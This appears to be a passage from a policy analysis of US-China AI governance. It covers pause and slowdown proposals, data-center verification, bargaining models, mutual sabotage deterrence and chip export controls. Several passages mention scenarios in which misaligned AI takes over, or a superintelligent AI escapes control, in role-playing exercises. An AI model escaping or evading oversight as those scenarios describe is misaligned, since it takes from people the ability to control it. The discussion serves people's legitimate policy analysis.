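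Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI," and they list this as a drawback, along with forgone benefits and possible leaks of sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. The halt therefore has to cover every country, and the coalition would use sanctions, and disruption if necessary, against countries that refused.

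Plan A treats a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, as a serious option. Kokotajlo's main objection is that a shutdown wouldn't last, and that when it ended the race would resume at full speed. He would reconsider if he were convinced that such agreements could hold for decades. His team has also run about ten role-playing exercises that began with the United States and China already wanting a deal. In roughly two of them, the players limited compute severely without monitoring what the chips were doing, and alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. This is weak evidence, since the exercises depend on what the players and organizers find plausible, but it illustrates why Kokotajlo wants capable AIs working on alignment during the slowdown.

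In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping the computing power used to train and run AI. The cap is meant to prevent AGI and superintelligence while developers build AI tools that stay under human control. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, is much more modest. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. A government could use such tools for Plan A, a halt or Amodei's slowdown.

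### First steps and the price of waiting

| Proposal | End state | Steps needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Superintelligence around 2040, after a monitored slowdown | Limits on compute for AI research; chip tracking; monitoring equipment and kits to refit data centers; government experts |
| MIRI draft | No superintelligence until it is safe | Finding existing chips and moving them into monitored facilities; tracking new ones; limits on training and research |
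| *Keep the Future Human* | AI tools under human control, without AGI | Counting compute, then capping it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The ability to pace automated AI development | Government backing for an international effort on the tools |

Most of these steps depend on verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that checks on data centers appear possible within a few years, given serious effort. Governments would need to install special-purpose hardware in the data centers and build a jointly verified facility to analyze sensitive data without revealing it. Kokotajlo is more optimistic and thinks a crash program could have the new monitored data centers working in six to 18 months. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that the continuing cost would be 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each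 new data center.

Kokotajlo points out that a deal could start today without new technology, if each country's inspectors visited the other's data centers and confirmed that the chips were off. But the chips would earn nothing while off. Refitting kits would let the chips keep serving customers, and if governments required monitoring equipment in new data centers now, most of the disruption would disappear within a few years.

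Waiting also leaves more chips to find, and the United States would have to rely on Chinese records or its own intelligence to find those made in China. Scher and colleagues add that the supply chain may spread to more companies and countries, and that better algorithms will let developers do more with the same compute. The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore permit more capable models each year unless the coalition lowered it or stopped research on better algorithms.

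Governments may run out of time to reach a deal. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which is before the deal in his scenario. In about 100 role-playing exercises, most of which started without a deal, the players representing governments often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped. Governments may well become more willing to sign as the danger grows, but by then they will have less time to prepare, which is a reason to build the monitoring equipment before anyone agrees to use it.

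This reasoning has led Kokotajlo to wish the scenario had begun differently, with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. One rule he suggests would require companies to spend 80 percent of their compute on customers and only 20 percent on research and training. He thinks research and training now take perhaps half, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. He expects China to gain only a little ground, because Chinese labs copy so much from American ones. American negotiators would also be more convincing if their own companies had already slowed down. Kokotajlo's first step is now similar to Amodei's, although Amodei would slow down only as much as the American lead allows.

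### A deal without rules for disputes

Plan A specifies how each country would watch the other and how it could destroy the other's chips, but says little about how they would settle disagreements without destroying chips. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want it banned. The US president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

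The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks this omits what governments most want from a treaty, a procedure that makes outcomes depend less on raw power. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is meant to provide one. A government would be unlikely to give a rival power over much of its economy without knowing how the two would settle disputes. The critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but judging whether an AI project had become dangerous would take a panel of experts, who would disagree. The country that depended less on AI chips might even gain if both sides' chips were destroyed.

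Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to impose, that he would welcome a better design, and that even the loose version is better than no deal. That may be true once the deal exists, but the objection is mainly that governments wouldn't sign it. The lack of structure also matters for safety, because Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the first years, when they have the least experience and no agreed procedure for overruling one another.

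The same critic fears mass surveillance, because governments would have physical access to most of what people do with AI. Kokotajlo said Plan A would still work with much more private use of AI than the scenario allows, so this objection is easier to answer than the one about disputes.

### Cheating with few chips

A hidden Chinese project could gain a great deal while American companies held back. The AI Futures team modeled one located under a hydroelectric station and running on smuggled chips. The team estimated that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal, and about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040.

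The team's estimate of how compute affects speed helps explain why the number is low. If ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, and the same pattern continues, 30 times less makes it about 14 times slower, so an explosion that would take an open project one year would take the hidden one about 14. But the team's interval for the sixfold slowdown is 3.5 to 8, which gives a range of six to 22 years, and six years from 2029 is 2035, when the open projects are due to pause. The calculation also ignores anything the hidden project could steal or learn from published research. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

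Kokotajlo replies that anyone who expects a small hidden cluster to reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centers to do it within months, which would make racing even more dangerous. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make the agreement easier to enforce. He also says the open projects could speed up just enough to stay ahead of a suspected cheat, which they couldn't do under a complete halt. After 2035, however, speeding up would mean breaking the pause.

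If somebody found a way to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, neither government would need a secret cluster. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's release post thinks researchers will probably find one if they can publish freely, and wants security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced results. Others replied that Plan A already slows algorithmic research, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, and that people have tried for years to invent brain-like designs without success. One person replied that secrecy wouldn't protect the deal, because if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's labs, as the first commenter proposed, both governments would learn of the discovery and either could use it in secret.

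MIRI's draft would address this risk by banning the research itself. Such a ban is harder to check than a limit on chips, and Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. The AI Futures team lists as an open question how much limits on large experiments would slow the improvement of algorithms. If they would slow it little, it says, governments may have to restrict total compute instead.

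## The case for building pressure and trading it for an agreement

Some people who want an agreement with China think the United States should first put pressure on Beijing to accept one. They would use many of the same tools as planners who put a national lead first, especially chip controls, but would trade the resulting advantage for limits on both countries. NATO tried something similar in 1979, when it decided to deploy new missiles in Europe and simultaneously offered to negotiate over them.

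### What terms Beijing would accept

Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed such an exchange in October 2026, soon after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. Salib and Goldstein expect Beijing to refuse permanent second place, so they want a deal that binds both countries. Under the deal, summarized in their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, the United States would refrain from throttling China's AI development, and both countries would slow down. If Beijing refuses, they want Washington to be ready to throttle.

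The word "permanent" matters because China is already in second place. A deal could probably leave the United States ahead for a few years if China could see a way to catch up, as it can under Plan A's shared ceiling.

Chris McGuire takes nearly the opposite view of the terms in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and ran US-China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council. Writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind. He argued that as long as China's leaders think they can close the gap, they will not accept real limits and will treat safety talks as a way to get technology. At the only official dialogue on AI safety up to that point, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

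McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's incentives. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that China keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, since American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear arms before that crisis but signed two agreements nine months after it. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. McGuire recommends maximum pressure, along with a dialogue confined to safety. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to welcome even modest limits on it, and would comply with the deal because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating.

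That last step requires the American lead to outlast the agreement. McGuire's enforcement mechanism would therefore put China in a position very close to the permanent second place that Salib and Goldstein say it will refuse.

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can settle which of them is right, but some of McGuire's own evidence counts against him. He writes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet Union's decline. According to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, when a columnist in Beijing mentioned American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire offers this history to explain why China distrusts arms control in general. But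 if Beijing learned from it that the weaker side should not make concessions to the stronger, weakening China seems a poor way to get concessions.

### A worked example

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used a simple bargaining model to ask why countries fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the losses. An AI race can be modeled the same way.

Suppose the United States expects to win 60 percent of what is at stake in a race, leaving China 40 percent, and that accidents, wasted money and the risk of war would take 20 percentage points from each side. The United States then expects to end up with 40 percent and China with 20 percent. For both, any deal that gives the United States between 40 and 80 percent and China the rest is better than racing.

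In general, if the United States expects a share *p* and loses *a* by racing, while China loses *c*, the bargaining range runs from *p − a* to *p + c*. Its width, *a + c*, does not depend on who is ahead.

| Situation | Share the US expects | Cost of racing to the US | Cost of racing to China | US share in deals both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 to 80 |
| Larger American lead | 75 | 20 | 20 | 55 to 95 |
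| Larger lead that also makes racing safer for the US | 75 | 5 | 20 | 70 to 95 |
| Pressure that hurts China without helping the US | 60 | 20 | 35 | 40 to 95 |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | 60 | 35 | 35 | 25 to 95 |

A larger lead shifts the range without narrowing it, but the range no longer includes an equal split, because the United States would rather race and end up with 55. If the lead also reduces the American loss from racing to 5 points, the range shrinks to between 70 and 95. China, which now expects only 5 points from a race, has a strong reason to negotiate, but the United States will no longer offer it more than 30. If Salib and Goldstein are right that Beijing won't settle for second place, which in this example means less than half, then a larger lead rules out a deal in both cases, although one was possible at the starting point (between 40 and 50).

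This creates a problem for anyone who wants a lead both as a safety margin and as leverage for an equal agreement. The safety margin makes racing less dangerous for the United States, which reduces its need for a deal. With an expected share of 75, the United States would accept an equal split only if the harm it suffered from racing came to at least 25 points. A president who shared Kokotajlo's view that AI is more likely than not to escape control in a race would put the harm far higher, and could favor equal terms even with a large lead.

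Much also depends on what the pressure does. Throttling that only damaged China would widen the range at the top and leave the equal split inside it. Chip controls also lengthen the American lead, so they both widen the range and shift it upward. Chinese retaliation pushes the other way, because it makes racing more harmful to the United States, and Beijing has the means to retaliate. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that in November 2026 China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, and that China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures against new American chip rules.

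So far the example has assumed that both governments agree on who would win. If each puts its own chances at 60 percent, the range narrows from 40 points to 20. Fearon thought such disagreements could survive negotiation because each side has reasons to exaggerate its strength. Published estimates of the American lead run from six weeks to 11 months, so both governments can easily be optimistic. The best argument for McGuire's approach is that a wide and obvious lead would be hard for Beijing to explain away. Such a lead would improve the chances of some deal, though not of an equal one.

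### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a threat that either country can make. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence rather than let it succeed, because the rival might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists.

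The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what the project was doing, which at most AI companies takes only a flaw in the office chat software or in employees' phones. Insiders or hackers could then sabotage a training run, and the victim might not notice because training runs often go wrong anyway. The attacker would next turn to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and to missiles as a last resort. Burying a data center for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could attack during construction.

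Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a national project that seeks a monopoly and a voluntary moratorium. They argue that China would attack the first or prepare to, and that the second would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." They would instead use that threat to get an agreement. A government that could disable a data center can demand to inspect it, and the owner has a reason to agree, because inspectors can confirm that the site only serves ordinary customers and should be left alone. AI systems might do the inspecting, reading the code on site and reporting only whether it complied. Eventually governments, by then richer and calmer, would develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits. The paper describes this outcome in only a few sentences and doesn't explain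 how the negotiations would go.

In the bargaining example, a mutual threat makes racing worse for both sides, so the range of deals both would accept widens in both directions and still includes the equal split. A mutual threat therefore fits Salib and Goldstein's premise better than a larger lead does. It also calls for a combination of first steps that neither camp would choose. Hendrycks and colleagues want more cyberweapons aimed at AI projects, more American chip factories and better tracking of chips, but they also want openness about data centers and an understanding that nobody will fortify them. They oppose trying to make American labs secure against a superpower because it would take years, it would drive out the Chinese citizens who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and China might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. A lead-first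 planner who hardened data centers would dismantle this kind of deterrence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI companies became very hard to hack or infiltrate, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and a standoff that depends on them would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats security strong enough to keep out a superpower as implausible, but many people in Washington are trying to achieve it.

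*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes a standoff of this kind as a possible default, and says stability requires each side to be able to see and disrupt what the other is doing. The precedents it cites include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases are good evidence that governments will sabotage a program they fear, but much weaker evidence that mutual threats keep the peace, because none of the targets posed a threat to its attacker's own nuclear program.

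Deterrence also needs a line that both sides can recognize. Hendrycks and colleagues draw it between research that people do with AI's help and fully autonomous AI research. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes self-improvement as a spectrum that the labs have been moving along for years. A government watching a rival move gradually along it might never settle on a time to attack, or might attack at a point the rival considered far too early.

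### Giving up the leverage

Leverage helps in a negotiation only if its holder is willing to give it up. Fearon's other main explanation for failed bargains is that neither side can commit to keeping them, and a trade of chips for inspections would have this problem. If the United States sells the chips first, China can keep them and expel the inspectors, and if China admits the inspectors first, the United States can keep its export controls.

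In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman consider conditional commitments, in which one country binds itself to cooperate if the other does. A public promise is a weak version. They doubt that any realistic commitment would be strong enough when a country thinks its survival is at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a later situation, in which the United States already has AI that could overpower other countries and wants to convince them that it won't do so. One suggestion is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern the models' behavior. The paper concedes that current training methods sometimes fail to make models follow such rules, and that other governments would need a way to check.

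The United States may also not want to trade away its export controls. McGuire would keep them out of the talks, so China could win only a modest limit on American AI. Amodei also wants to keep the controls while coordinating with China. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed controls to secure a slowdown, so Beijing has little reason to think that a slowdown would end them.

The US government has given up some of its leverage, but for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some advanced chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, after Trump had asked for 20 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December he allowed sales of more powerful chips for 25 percent (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). These deals show that Washington is willing to relax its controls. But they did not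 require China to restrain its AI development, and China may now wait for another such offer before it admits inspectors.

Beijing was not eager to buy the chips either. FDD noted reports that Beijing would limit purchases of some of the approved chips and exclude them from domestic subsidy programs. A few months earlier, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. This may have been a negotiating posture, since Chinese companies and officials have often called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI. The government may also want a domestic industry more than it wants the chips, even if the companies want them.

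A staged exchange would ease the problem of trust. Rhodium Group examines a scenario in which Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large US cloud providers. Rented chips seem much better suited to a trade than sold ones, because Washington could cut off access as soon as inspectors had to leave. But China would keep any models it had already trained, and it would be accepting the dependence on the US that its chip policy is meant to end.

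*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) rejects a package deal. It argues that talks on catastrophic risks should be kept apart from the economic contest and should aim only to let each side see what the other fears and is doing about it. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain the country. An offer of inspections backed by a threat of throttling would look much like such an attempt. McGuire also wants to separate safety from trade, but to protect the controls rather than the talks.

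Events in late 2026 offer some evidence for and against this case. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. In November, days before the two met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centers. Rhodium Group calls this the department's biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The summit was still warm, and China's account of it promised more cooperation on AI, so the pressure did not end the talks. But the channel was agreed before the rule was issued, so the rule did not bring it about. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) summarizes what the leaders had agreed at their earlier meetings as better communication about AI risks, which falls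 far short of limits on development.

### Whether chips are the right thing to trade

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls are a weaker lever than the US government believes. Smugglers get around them, and developers increasingly improve models with better algorithms, as DeepSeek did when it released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. A country can also gain a great deal by spreading AI through its economy, even without the best models. The paper proposes adding other controls, coordinated with allies: thresholds on the compute used for training, restrictions on who can run powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers.

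Supporters of this approach reply that the hardware gap remains enormous. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Better algorithms also help American companies, which have far more chips to run them on.

Most of Chatham House's argument is about whether the chip controls can stop Chinese AI. Even if they can't, they are useful in a negotiation as long as China wants them lifted, and it evidently does, since its diplomats spent a safety meeting complaining about them. Chatham House is more convincing on American inconsistency. Trump scrapped Biden's main rule on chip exports in May 2025 and then relaxed other controls, while Congress worked on a bill to tighten them. Beijing can't rely much on American threats or promises when the president may waive the controls and Congress may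 overturn a deal.

The leverage may also expire. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms have to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage would be 17 times if China's chip industry grew slowly, but only five times if it grew quickly. In the second case, Washington's position would be strongest around 2027, so negotiators who held out for a bigger lead could wait too long. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between strict enforcement and open dealing is more likely than either, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting. Under such a policy, Beijing would still have its reasons for building its own chips, and Washington would have less to offer each year.

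## How much chip export controls lengthen the American lead

Planners who prioritize a national lead want chip controls to widen it, and negotiators who would trade the controls away need to know how much they add to the American lead. The US government has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, but the effect is hard to measure because the rules have changed direction several times and Chinese companies have found ways around most of them.

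### Four years of changing rules

The rules of October 2022 covered all chips above certain performance limits. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. In December 2024, the bureau revised its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). In April 2025, it began requiring a license to export the H20.

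The US government began loosening its chip export controls in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system for licensing chip exports worldwide. In July it lifted the H20 restrictions, but China then limited H20 imports. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), had officials review license applications for such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this could let up to one million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year.

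By late May the government was tightening controls again. It confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries needed licenses wherever they were located, according to the legal bulletin *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The biggest change came on November 19, with a rule on remote access. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted across linked data centers. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses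 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

### Owning, making and renting chips

Limits on selling finished chips can work within months, but chips that get through keep running for years. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect, but the effect lasts longer because a factory can't easily make up for lacking the best machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030.

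Remote-use controls cover chips that Chinese companies rent. Until November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent them from a data center in Malaysia. These controls could take effect faster than other chip controls, because a provider can cut off a customer in a day. But they are hard to enforce, because officials have to know who is using a chip as well as where it is.

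### Evidence that Chinese labs are short of chips

Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions, according to the Hudson Institute testimony. Executives may have other reasons to say this, such as excusing a weak model or lobbying Beijing to allow imports. Resale prices are more persuasive evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which companies with enough chips would not pay.

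Chinese factories are far from filling the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the stockpile should run out by the end of the year. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

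These figures compare chip specifications. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips in a single system, but its less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about new models. Unnamed sources said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source said the new rule could push the launch into 2027.

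Adding six months between a Chinese lab's releases can lengthen the average American lead over that lab by only three months. Suppose each of the lab's new models is two months behind the frontier on release day. With a release every six months, the lab's lag grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. With a release every year, it grows from two months to 14, and averages eight. The average lag would increase by less for China as a whole if several labs released models in turn, and by more if the delayed models were also further behind on release day.

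Z.AI also showed how labs might adapt. While GLM-5.5 was late, the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing power. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would have provided most of China's AI computing power.

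Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. The first began with indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone to China or gone missing. Two cases account for about 90 percent of that total, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounted the total for allegations that might prove false, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's gray market by the likely volume each handled, and got 700,000.

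The detection rate for smuggling matters most and is the hardest to know. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk are close to Epoch AI's. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's estimate and Epoch AI used parts of the same work to model the gray market.

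Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found similar mismatches and estimated that China had more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, which is enough power for roughly a million H100s, counting servers and cooling. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on chip shipments. The customs category they used includes ordinary servers, but the average price of the machines suggests that many contained AI chips.

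Smuggling also seems to have grown because the controls were working. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before the tighter rules of October 2023. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024.

### Rented chips and copied answers

Chinese companies may have rented about as much computing power as smugglers brought in. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount rented between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents, and thinks the real number is probably near the low end. The upper figure is a ceiling that counts everything cloud companies could have rented out after supplying American frontier labs.

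If the central estimates are right, smuggling and renting had roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies got from chips bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025, although the two estimates cover slightly different dates. Some of the smuggled and rented computing power also reached the labs that matter most for the American lead. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported the US government's allegation that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign cloud services to train its models.

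The November rule had effects within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. But they point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

Chinese labs can also narrow the American lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. American labs began blocking this more effectively in the same months that Washington was cutting off access to rented chips. One of the Business Times sources said these safeguards were partly why GLM-5.5 was late. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell how much the chip rule contributed.

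### Did the controls build China's chip industry?

Critics say the controls are helping to create a Chinese chip industry that will make them useless. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from American restrictions. Chinese chipmakers' rising share of their home market is also consistent with this, but their share would have risen even if they had not increased production, because Nvidia was selling fewer chips there.

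Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* reports that China published a national chip plan in 2014 and put $26.1 billion into an investment fund. Export controls probably gave Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic chips, but they can't account for the whole effort to build a domestic industry, and equipment controls make that effort more expensive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

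How much export controls help depends on when the United States needs the lead. The International Center for Law and Economics quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that the restrictions will help China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term." If the most dangerous AI systems arrive by 2030, as many people on both sides of the roadmap dispute expect, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the mid-2030s will come too late to affect the lead. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) argues that the controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. That delay might be enough for a lead-first planner who wants a year or two for alignment research.

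### Whether the gap narrowed as the controls tightened

Critics of the controls often argue that Chinese models caught up while the controls were in force. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites strong models such as DeepSeek's to suggest that technical adaptation can offset a shortage of chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China and the advanced democracies as equal in AI models, although the democracies dominate chips and cloud computing.

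It isn't clear that the gap narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it had shrunk in cyber skills, but most of the other published estimates come from different tests, so they can't be read as a trend over time.

The US government also relaxed the controls between mid-2025 and early 2026, and hardly limited chip rental until November. Smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. Chinese labs therefore had access to more American hardware during much of the period in which they are said to have caught up without it. New chips also take months to install and test before anyone can train a model on them, so the gap in one year partly reflects the previous year's rules.

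Even a reliable narrowing trend wouldn't show what would have happened without controls, because nobody can observe a China with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. The Chinese labs might have been two months behind instead of seven, or they might have been ahead. Amazon is a very rough comparison. It faces no export controls, yet its best open model is about twice as far behind the frontier as Moonshot's, so plenty of chips evidently don't guarantee a model near the frontier. But the two companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what Moonshot could do with Amazon's hardware.

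The record shows that the controls, as enforced until late 2026, did not produce a lasting one-year lead, but they may still have lengthened the American lead.

The November rule is a better test because it was sudden and some Chinese labs relied on rented chips more than others. If the labs that rented most fall further behind than those with enough chips of their own, the chip rule is the most likely cause, since the crackdown on distillation affects both groups. The results probably won't be clear before mid-2027.

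### Rhodium Group's three paths

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. On its transactional path, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. On its enforcement path, Washington restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

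| Path | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement gives the United States a bigger advantage in every column, but the comparison changes if enforcement makes Chinese chip output grow faster. In the worst case for the controls, China's industry grows slowly under the transactional path and quickly under enforcement. The American advantage in 2030 is fivefold under both, and enforcement increases it only in the years before. Epoch AI's forecast of a memory shortage makes fast growth before 2028 look unlikely, which favors enforcement for anyone who mainly cares about the next two years.

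Rhodium Group considers an inconsistent middle path most likely, and the American advantage would then presumably fall somewhere between what the two clearer policies would produce. Both of those policies require closing the smuggling and rental loopholes first, because Chinese companies have little reason to rent through supervised American providers while unsupervised ones are available.

### How many months the controls add

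How many months of lead a 12-fold advantage in computing power provides depends partly on how fast China's supply grows. Halving that supply would set China back by the time it takes to double, which would be a year if it otherwise doubled annually. Chinese labs could recover some of that time by using better algorithms or putting more of their chips into training. Moving chips to training would leave fewer for customers, so the controls may do more to limit how much AI China can run than how good its best model is. That limit might matter a great deal to an armed force, but it doesn't give American developers much extra time for alignment research.

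Estimates in months are scarcer. Parekh describes the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine as the new restrictions take effect, and Ahmed also gives nine months as the upper figure. That would be an increase of three to six months, in line with the three months that Moonshot's slower releases would add to its average lag. This agreement is weak evidence, because all these figures come from reporting in the same few days of November. The crackdown on distillation would also account for part of the increase.

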